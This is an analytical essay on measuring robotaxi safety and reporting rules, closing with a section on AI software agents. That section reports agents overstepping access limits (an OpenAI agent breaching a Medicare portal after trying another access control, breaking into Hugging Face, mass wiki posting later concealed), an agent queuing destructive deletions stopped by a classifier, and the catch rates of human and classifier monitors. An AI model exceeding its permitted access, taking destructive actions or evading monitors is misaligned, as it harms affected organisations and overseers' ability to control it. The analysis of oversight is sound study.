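The institute's human benchmark includes many fast roads that Waymo rarely used. About 20% of the human crashes happened where the speed limit was above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. We can put an upper limit on how much this helps Waymo by deleting all those human crashes but keeping the miles people drove on those roads. This understates the human crash rate, yet Waymo's rate is still 61% lower. If we also delete the 24% of human crashes with no recorded speed limit, Waymo's rate is 45% lower.

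Rain makes even less difference. Only 5% of the human crashes happened on wet roads, and deleting all of them changes the reduction from 68% to 67%. Neither study covers a city with much snow.

Darkness, by contrast, may bias the comparison against Waymo. It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of the human ones. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the benchmark understates the risks they face. Nobody can test this with the public figures, because human mileage isn't available by hour.

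### People in and around the car

No safety driver was on board during these miles, so takeovers from the driver's seat can't explain the lower crash rate as they might for Tesla's supervised system. Teoh and colleagues excluded 25 Waymo crashes that happened with a person supervising. Remote staff can still help, but they are part of the service whose crashes the studies count.

In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the institute's study, the car was empty. Empty cars reduce injuries without any improvement in the driving. Of the 31 crashes with empty cars, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with occupied cars.

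If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, and someone had been hurt in all seven crashes of unreported severity, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes instead of 14. Its injury crash rate would still be 61% below the human rate. Crashes in which an airbag deployed provide another check, because airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo has passengers. Waymo's rate of those crashes is 82% below the human rate.

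If other drivers prevented many more crashes for robotaxis than for each other, we would expect them to fail sometimes, leading to extra rear-end collisions. But Waymo's latest figures show 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected, though the reduction at intersections is 96%.

The institute's data on rear-end crashes are less conclusive. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, but the uncertainty interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

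Combining crash data from several years of software could hide a recent decline in safety. Comparing the latest figures with Waymo's previous edition gives some reassurance. Between April and June 2026, the fleet drove another 50.7 million miles and recorded about 27 more injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. The count of serious crashes did not rise. Late reports could still add to these numbers, and three months is too short to reveal a rare new fault.

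### Deaths

At the national rate of about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Crashes involving its driverless cars have killed two people, according to the counts cited earlier. Even at the national rate, chance alone would produce two or fewer deaths over that distance more than 40% of the time.

This calculation mixes two units, however. The national rate counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts crashes that its vehicles were in. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national total rises by one, but *two* vehicles have been in a fatal crash. The institute's data allow a comparison by vehicle. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate Waymo's cars would have been in

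$$271.3\text{ million}\times\frac{2.2}{100\text{ million}}\approx 6\text{ fatal crashes}$$

If six fatal crashes were expected, there would be a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer, which just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Six is also probably too high for the slower streets where Waymo drives, so the evidence is weaker than the 6% suggests. Two fatal crashes is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

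Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare death rates statistically, and it doesn't publish a comparison. Its category for serious injury "or worse" includes deaths, but serious injuries are much more common and largely determine the result. The company also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, though their results depend on how accurate the simulations are. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

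Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out". That estimate is reasonable because, at the national fatality rate, a billion miles would result in about 11 deaths, and five or fewer would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach a billion miles in early 2030, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

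### Companies without usable mileage

The institute also identified 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies, but it couldn't calculate their crash rates without usable mileage data.

Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes. Human drivers would have that many in about 10 million miles at the study's average rate, or in 17 million at the lower rate for San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes happened. Cruise's cars crashed less often than human drivers if they drove much more than 17 million miles, and more often if they drove much less. From their mileage we could learn something about robotaxis as a group that we can't learn from Waymo's record.

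Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. Tesla's published total of driverless miles is still too small for a useful comparison of serious injuries.

### What a fair comparison should include

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a common list of 15 recommendations for comparing an automated fleet's crash rate with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its contributors included people from Waymo, Cruise, the institute, Swiss Re and several universities.

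Some recommendations concern the data. Crash and mileage figures should be comparable for automated and human-driven cars. Where a bias remains, researchers should test how much it affects the results or choose the assumption that makes the automated fleet look worse, as the institute did when it counted its "maybe" cases as Waymo crashes. Studies should also give a margin of error and describe where and how the fleet operated.

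Scanlon and colleagues also warn against applying one manufacturer's results to others, and against assuming that a fleet with few minor crashes will have few severe ones. They prefer crashes per mile to miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by 25%, though both add 250,000 miles.

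It is just as important to use the same units for the fleet and the national benchmark. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet counts each of its cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right benchmark. Using the first would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

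By Waymo's own assessment, its research follows the checklist. But the checklist is mainly about crash rates, so a study could follow all 15 recommendations without mentioning that robotaxis had illegally passed school buses.

### The sceptics' best arguments

In a Bloomberg article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) challenged the industry's confidence. Gizmodo's summary stressed that much of the data behind Waymo's claims comes from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the evidence shows an 80% to 90% lower risk of serious crashes, and accused Zipper of "dancing around the data".

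Zipper's title is right about deaths and about robotaxis in general. It is too sceptical about Waymo's injury crashes, especially since the institute published its study six months after his article. The reliance on company data is a weakness, but for a mileage error to reverse the result, Waymo would have to have driven about 48 million miles while claiming 271 million.

A better objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to compare Waymo either with how people actually drive or with how well a person *could* drive, and that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average. Some may have one, but nobody has good mileage data for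 sober, attentive drivers.

A New York research team compared Waymo with a stricter benchmark, the city's professional for-hire drivers. The team claims these drivers are 14 times safer than typical ones, according to Gothamist. By the team's calculation, Waymo's national rate of serious crashes was about 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire vehicles, but its rate for all injury crashes was 67% lower.

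The first result depends on only three Waymo crashes. If the for-hire rate is treated as exact, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times that rate, which is too wide to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three crashes. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla, driven by a person at 98 mph, hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed an occupant of another car, which bumped the Waymo.

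Without that crash, the two rates would be about equal. But deleting it only from Waymo's side would be unfair, because taxis also get hit while waiting at red lights. A larger problem is that the study compares driving in other cities with driving in New York, where streets and traffic differ. Waymo raised this objection and also questioned how the team defined a serious injury.

Zipper argues in an interview with Streetsblog NYC (2026) that robotaxis might lead people to take more car trips or give up public transport, and that enough extra driving could cause more crashes in total even if every mile were safer. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% for this to happen, which it considers unrealistic.

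That reply gets the arithmetic wrong and understates Waymo's case. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi has 0.18 times the human rate. It could drive about 5.6 miles ($1/0.18$) for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. Even with empty trips between passengers, a robotaxi that replaces private car journeys is unlikely to drive that much further.

If a robotaxi trip doesn't replace a trip in a human-driven car, for example because the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, any crash it has is an additional one. The effect on total injuries therefore depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which none of these crash studies measured.

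## What do regulators require fleets to report besides crashes?

The US government does not require robotaxi companies to report near-misses. California comes closest, with rules adopted in April 2026 that require reports of hard braking, stranded cars and some system failures. But the hard-braking rule applies only to cars being tested, so the state's figures don't count hard braking by fleets carrying paying passengers.

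### The federal crash order

NHTSA has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. Companies have five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated cars, but not for driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD, the same deadline applies if any vehicle had to be towed.

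Companies must include less serious crashes of automated cars in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report a crash only if no other vehicle was involved or their car hit something.

An operator may have to report a crash even if its car didn't touch anything. In the invented trip at the start, the robotaxi braked for a plastic bag and the van behind swerved into the next lane, which was empty, so the operator had nothing to report. If the van had hit another car there and done $2,000 of damage, the operator would have had to report it, because the order includes collisions to which its car's braking contributed or allegedly contributed.

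The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report some minor crashes. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, gives the example of another vehicle hitting an automated car and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequences. Companies have not had to report such crashes since June 16, 2025. If they made up 30 of a fleet's 100 crashes a year, its reported count would fall to 70 without any change in how it drove.

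The amendment also ended the monthly reports that companies filed when they had no crashes. A month without reports from a company could now mean either that it had no crashes or that it failed to report them. Fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation discourage such failures.

Companies can still ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written description of the crash. Analysts need the version to tell whether an update has fixed a fault, and two of Tesla's reports mentioned a remote driver only in the description.

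In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. Most of the 14 public comments supported extending the order. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work. NHTSA's reply, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), rejected proposals to add near-misses because they would increase the burden on companies. The agency also declined to add mileage, explaining that the order exists to give early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It saw no need for independent checks, which would delay the reports.

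NHTSA can investigate events other than crashes, as it did with Waymo and school buses, but it relies on complaints and the press to learn of them.

The objection about burden would be right if companies had to write up each near-miss as they do a crash. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers, and that complying with the whole order takes the industry 19,208 hours a year. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and brakes hard once every 1,000 miles. At two hours each, its 4,000 weekly reports would take 8,000 hours, so in three weeks one company would exceed the industry's current annual total. But a hard-braking report needs little more than a time, a place and a few measurements, which software could copy from the car's log.

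The order's reporting duty lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulations, which could reopen the argument about mileage and near-misses. The agency has also asked the White House budget office to renew an approval granted for three years in March 2023, because companies don't have to answer a federal demand for information that lacks one. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA has withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles.

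### What California collects

California's DMV adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking as new measures of safety. What a company has to report depends on its permit. The table combines the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Deployment includes any service that charges passengers.

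| What the company reports | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, in the federal format | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, but the scope is unclear |
| Immobilizations (stranded cars) | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |

The monthly reporting requirements, other than those for crashes, began 120 days after the rules took effect. For deployed fleets, the first reports cover the first full quarter. A company with nothing to report has to say so, which removes the ambiguity the federal amendment created. California will keep requiring crash reports in the June 2025 federal format even if NHTSA rescinds its order.

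The mileage figures will include how far each car drove, with supervised and driverless test miles listed separately, but not the road type or time of day. Researchers will still have to get those details from the companies before they can match a fleet with a human benchmark.

### From disengagements to system failures

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the state ended its disengagement reports because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and so gave no meaningful insight into safety. Some commenters on the draft rules had called the reports burdensome and proposed counting system failures instead.

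The DMV was right that raw disengagement counts are a poor measure of safety, as Waymo's simulations showed. But it exaggerated when it said the old rule covered *any* deactivation of the automation. The definition quoted by the California State Assembly covered failures the technology detected and takeovers needed for safety, so ending the reports removed some useful evidence.

Companies testing with a safety driver must now report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must report it even if their own simulations predict that no crash would have happened without the takeover.

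A dead sensor is clearly a malfunction, but it is less clear whether the term covers a car whose equipment works normally but whose software steers it towards a cyclist. The DMV could argue that it does, because the definition includes "degraded" performance and the form lists software issues among the possible causes. A company could reply that the system worked as designed and made a bad decision. The DMV's explanation might support the company, since it says the reports should reflect performance problems "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

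The wording for deployed fleets is even less clear. One paragraph refers to takeovers by a person in the driver's seat who must be ready to drive. The next requires every company with a deployment permit to report system failures each quarter. The California State Assembly understood this duty to cover all permits. But if only takeovers from the driver's seat count as failures, the operator of a driverless robotaxi could report none every quarter, however often its software malfunctioned, because nobody in the car can take over.

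### Stranded cars

The immobilization reports address San Francisco's old complaint about blocked streets. A driverless car is immobilized when it stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, on the spot or remotely. The company has to report how long the car was stopped, what steps it took to move the car, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. It also has to report whether another of its cars was stranded within 50 metres at the same time.

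These details would help reveal a failure that affects a whole fleet. An analyst could find a cluster from the times and coordinates, even if the cars are more than 50 metres apart.

A car that eventually drives away by itself probably doesn't count, even if it has blocked the lane for half an hour. It is unclear whether a car counts if a remote assistant gets it moving, because the definition mentions only retrieval and driving, while the reporting form lists an assistant's command as one way to move a stranded car. In the San Francisco power cut, the Waymos that reportedly needed manual retrieval would have counted, but those that later finished their trips would not.

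### Hard braking

A company has to report a braking event if the automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This duty applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, according to the California State Assembly and the adopted text. A company applying to deploy a fleet has to submit its braking events from the previous 12 months. After that, the deployment rules require no braking reports.

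That leaves out most of the state's automated driving. All companies drove just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of more than 22 million a year. Regulators will therefore know more about how small test fleets brake than about how the robotaxis most people in California meet do.

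For the cars it covers, the report gives the type of object that triggered the braking, the distance to it and the speed at which the gap was closing. From these an analyst can calculate the time to collision and the braking that was needed. Suppose a robotaxi closes at 10 metres per second on a slower car 20 metres ahead. The time to collision is 2 seconds and the required deceleration is 2.5 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s², it has braked more than twice as hard as necessary, which could endanger whoever is behind. The form also has an option for braking with no recognised object, which should identify many cases of braking for nothing.

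The rule covers only braking by the automated system. If a safety driver brakes to avoid a cyclist, or the driver of a following van brakes to avoid the robotaxi, the event isn't reportable as hard braking. The rule also leaves out cases where the car should have braked but didn't, and all hard braking on streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where cars are more likely to meet children and cyclists.

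The mileage reports cause a second problem because they don't separate those streets from faster roads. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in a month, half of them on roads the braking rule covers, and has 100 reportable events. The next month it drives the same distance, but only a quarter of it on those roads. If its driving there is unchanged, it will have about 50 events. Anyone who divides braking events by total miles would conclude that its rate had halved.

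### Three events without a crash

Here is how the American rules would treat three invented events, none of which involves a collision.

| Event | Federal order | California |
|---|---|---|
| During a supervised test on a 25 mph street, the car drifts towards a cyclist and the safety driver steers away | Not reported | Reported only if the drift counts as a system failure |
| On a 40 mph road, a driverless car brakes from 40 to 20 mph at 6 m/s² for a plastic bag | Not reported | Reported if the car is on test, but not if it is deployed |
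| A driverless car stops in a traffic lane for 25 minutes until an employee drives it away | Not reported | Reported |

The cyclist came closest to being hurt, but a company can most easily justify leaving that event out. The most detailed report is about the car stuck in traffic, which may have endangered nobody, because it is easy to define when a car is stationary.

An illegal pass of a school bus fits none of the categories in the table. California handles traffic violations like this through a separate process. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an automated car breaks a traffic law. The company has to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. The DMV can also demand information about an incident it learns of from the public or online. Neither power requires a company to disclose an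 illegal pass that nobody else saw.

### The United Nations and European rules

Regulators elsewhere have tied reporting to vehicle approval. In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems that requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. The regulation does not apply directly in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

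The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, divides safety-relevant events into critical and non-critical occurrences. Critical occurrences are collisions that cause an injury, significant damage or an airbag deployment. Non-critical ones include emergency manoeuvres made to prevent a collision, so a near-miss can qualify. Manufacturers report to the approval authority every year, and within a month if an occurrence needs a remedy.

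This requirement is broader than the American federal order and, unlike California's hard-braking reports, continues after a fleet goes into service. But it has no numerical threshold like California's 5 m/s², so one manufacturer might call a firm stop an emergency manoeuvre when another would call it ordinary driving. If their annual totals differed, regulators would need the underlying data to tell whether the vehicles drove differently or the manufacturers used different definitions.

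### Confidential reports in aviation

In aviation, people can report their own mistakes in confidence. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can describe a dangerous event whether or not it caused harm. NASA removes the names before adding a report to a database that anyone can search.

People who file reports also get some protection from punishment. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it can still find that a violation occurred, but it will usually waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days. The reports go to NASA, so people do not have to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licence.

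The database can reveal hazards that no automatic threshold would catch, such as a confusing chart or two flights with similar call signs. But its counts can't be used as accident or near-miss rates, because nobody knows what share of events people report. If reports of close calls at one airport rise from 20 one year to 60 the next, the airport may have become three times as dangerous, or its controllers may have started encouraging each other to file. The protection also skews which events get reported, because a pilot who may have broken a rule has a stronger reason to write than one who only saw something worrying.

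A similar system could be useful for robotaxis, since safety drivers and remote assistants see errors that never reach a regulator. It would work less well for driverless cars, because there is often no human witness and the only account of the event may be a log that the company owns.

### Why companies keep the data

Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 employees of autonomous-vehicle companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and a competitive advantage. The data are also expensive to collect and prepare, and reveal a lot about how a company improves its software. Office politics could make it difficult to share the data even between teams at the same company.

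Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and an employee's account may differ from company policy. But the explanation is plausible, because a recording of a strange junction that confused one company's cars could save a rival months of testing. Companies could keep the recordings private and still publish a monthly count of near-misses by type and speed. The count would help competitors far less than the recordings would, and the public could see whether such events were becoming more common.

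Companies also have reason to be cautious about reporting near-misses, because the company that reports the most may look the most dangerous even if it simply has the best monitoring. Penalizing high counts gives companies an incentive to monitor less carefully.

Fleet operators might also lower their hard-braking count without making the cars safer. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) when an obstacle appears. Once the brakes take hold, it needs 18.8 metres to stop at 6 m/s², which California counts as hard braking. If engineers cap the braking at 4.9 m/s², the car needs 23 metres and the stop no longer appears in the reports. When there is plenty of room, the gentler braking does no harm and may protect the car behind. But if the obstacle is 20 metres away when braking begins, the capped car hits it at about 12 mph, whereas braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped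 the car in time.

No company is known to have done this. Regulators could make it less tempting by looking at braking together with crashes and times to collision, and by asking a company about a rise in reports before punishing it.

### What access to the logs would add

Independent access would let an auditor check how a company classified its events. Suppose a fleet has 20,000 takeovers in a year and reports 50 of them as system failures. An auditor draws 1,000 at random from the remaining 19,950 and finds five that the company should have reported. That suggests about 100 missing failures, twice the number reported. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230, but the sample would still show that the official count was too low.

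An auditor could check near-misses the same way, by sampling stretches of driving instead of takeovers and searching the raw sensor recordings for any the software failed to detect.

The California DMV can already demand video, sensor information and braking commands from the 30 seconds before a collision, and can ask for similar material about system failures and traffic violations. Companies must preserve the sensor data from a collision for three years. The rules set no period for near-misses, so a company may delete the recording before anyone knows to ask for it. Storing every recording would be expensive and mean keeping video of millions of passers-by. A company could instead keep a small random sample of its driving recordings, along with those from the moments around every takeover and hard stop, for an auditor to examine under a confidentiality agreement.

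## Do fleets of AI software agents have the same gaps in their records?

Fleets of AI software agents have the same gaps, and the harm they do is often harder to notice than a road crash. An agent is an AI model that can use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at once, for customers or in its own tests, and these copies form a fleet as a company's robotaxis do. Some need a person's approval for each action, while others work alone for long stretches.

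In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. Until then, a list of the fleet's known incidents would not have included this one.

### What to count instead of miles

Nobody has settled on a unit of exposure for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, says there isn't even an agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, but when other companies build agents on its models, it receives separate requests that it can't reliably group into sessions. For those agents, it counted tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command.

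Which agent looks safer can depend on the unit used to calculate error rates. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks and delete the wrong file in five of them. The first makes 10 tool calls per task and the second makes 100. Their error rates per task are equal, but the second looks ten times safer per tool call. Errors per hour would make a faster model look worse, because it does the same work in less time.

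For some harms, the number of risky actions is a better denominator than the total number of actions. A fleet that mostly reads files could make a million tool calls with almost no risk of permanent damage, just as a robotaxi fleet can drive a million miles in dry weather without testing its software in rain. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. But Anthropic had its own model classify the calls, and privacy rules kept its researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

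There is also no human benchmark for software agents. Police records give a rough count of human drivers' crashes, but there is no similar count of how often office workers delete the wrong file or open one they shouldn't.

### Incidents that came to light months later

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Medicare's statistics portal.

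OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days later. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

The agency had not noticed the breach. Australia's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach because of a more conspicuous incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed its earlier training and tests and found activity at three other Australian public bodies. Similarly, Austin's police looked for Waymos in their school-bus footage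 only after an incident in Atlanta.

The failed attempt at the Institute, just before the breach, was a near-miss. The agent would not have reached the Medicare portal if OpenAI had stopped it when it first tried to get past an access control.

OpenAI's first account of the breach also differed from its later one. Its September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Services Australia repeated this in a briefing that described the incident as low impact. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Both accounts say OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records.

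Other incidents took months to become public too.

| What happened | When | Disclosed or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents used the public internet to share files | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | July 2026 |
| A Google model entered three companies' systems during a test | May 2026 | September 2026 |
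| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files | June 2026 | September 2026 |

The dates of the first two come from The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The May date for Google's case is less certain because it comes from a brief Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

Some of the delay comes from companies deciding what to disclose. OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the posts and chose not to disclose them. The company later said it had not considered the activity a security incident. The public found out because outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure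 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Delays in discovering incidents make a fast-growing fleet look safer than it is. Suppose that use of an agent doubles every 12 weeks, and that each incident takes 12 weeks to come to light. The fleet has then done half of its total work in the last 12 weeks, and nobody knows of any incident from that period. Dividing the known incidents by the total work therefore gives half the true rate. If use doubled every six weeks, as the number of Claude Code users did in early 2026, three-quarters of the incidents would still be unknown.

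Insurers use past delays to estimate how many claims customers have yet to file. AI developers could estimate undiscovered incidents the same way, but their estimates would probably be too low. They can measure the delay only for incidents that somebody eventually found, so their sample leaves out those that stay hidden longest, just as Wald's sample left out the planes that didn't return.

OpenAI has not finished its own count. On October 6, its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company was reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

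### How much human approval prevents

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began replacing these requests on most of its plans with auto mode, which uses a second program, called a classifier, to check each action and block those that look destructive or irreversible.

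Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions. The company reads this as a sign that many people click without looking, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show that. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is better evidence of careless clicking because it shows that they do object when they stop to read.

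Anthropic also measured people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers also became less careful, catching about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

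With agents, a developer can use this experiment to measure the catch rate instead of guessing it. A robotaxi company can't run it on public roads, because it would have to steer cars towards cyclists to see whether the safety drivers reacted. If these rates held in ordinary use, then by the catch-rate formula given earlier, 86% of a model's dangerous commands would go ahead under human review and 11% under the classifier. Switching from human review to the classifier would make the same model's record look almost eight times better.

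Adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. People might do better if they saw only a few requests a day that the classifier had flagged as doubtful, but the study did not test this.

These results come from the company that sells the product. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions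 in material that an agent reads.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested that risk with 72 attack scenarios, each run 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. If every attempt was independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. If all ten runs of a scenario would always end the same way, there were only 72 independent tests, and the limit is about 4%. Neither limit covers attackers who keep adjusting their methods until one works.

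Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use has a selection problem because it comes from sessions that the company's safety system had flagged. Among these, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally dangerous. Auto-mode sessions might attract more flags because they run longer. To rule this out, readers would need the total number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged.

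### Interruptions are not prevented accidents

People also supervise agents by interrupting them. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

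Most of these interruptions probably prevented no harm. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have stopped a damaging action, but the categories don't separate those from corrections of style. Interruption counts therefore measure prevented harm as poorly as raw disengagement counts do.

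A fall in interruptions is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so better work probably explains part of the fall. The rest could be due to staff trusting the model more, whether or not that trust was justified.

Actions blocked by the classifier are closer to near-misses. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 machines' worth of work and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips before the classifier stopped it. Anthropic presents this and two similar cases as evidence that auto mode works. They are, but they also show that the model still attempts such actions. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a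 blocked action, but nobody has published how many of those actions would have done damage.

### How much "no known harm" proves

A developer writes a risk report to argue that a model's risks are acceptable, and may want to cite an earlier model's deployment in it. If millions of people have used a similar model for months without any known serious harm, that is some evidence that the new model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of any harm that occurred the developer would have discovered.

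Suppose serious incidents occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per session, and people eventually discover a share $d$ of them. The rate of *known* incidents is then $d\lambda$. After $n$ sessions with no known incident, the 3/n rule gives

$$d\lambda \le \frac{3}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda \le \frac{3}{dn}$$

With 30 million sessions and no recorded serious incident, the upper limit on the rate of serious incidents is one per 10 million sessions if people discover every incident. If they discover only one in 20, the limit rises to one per 500,000. If nobody can estimate $d$, the share of incidents that people discover, the clean record sets no useful limit.

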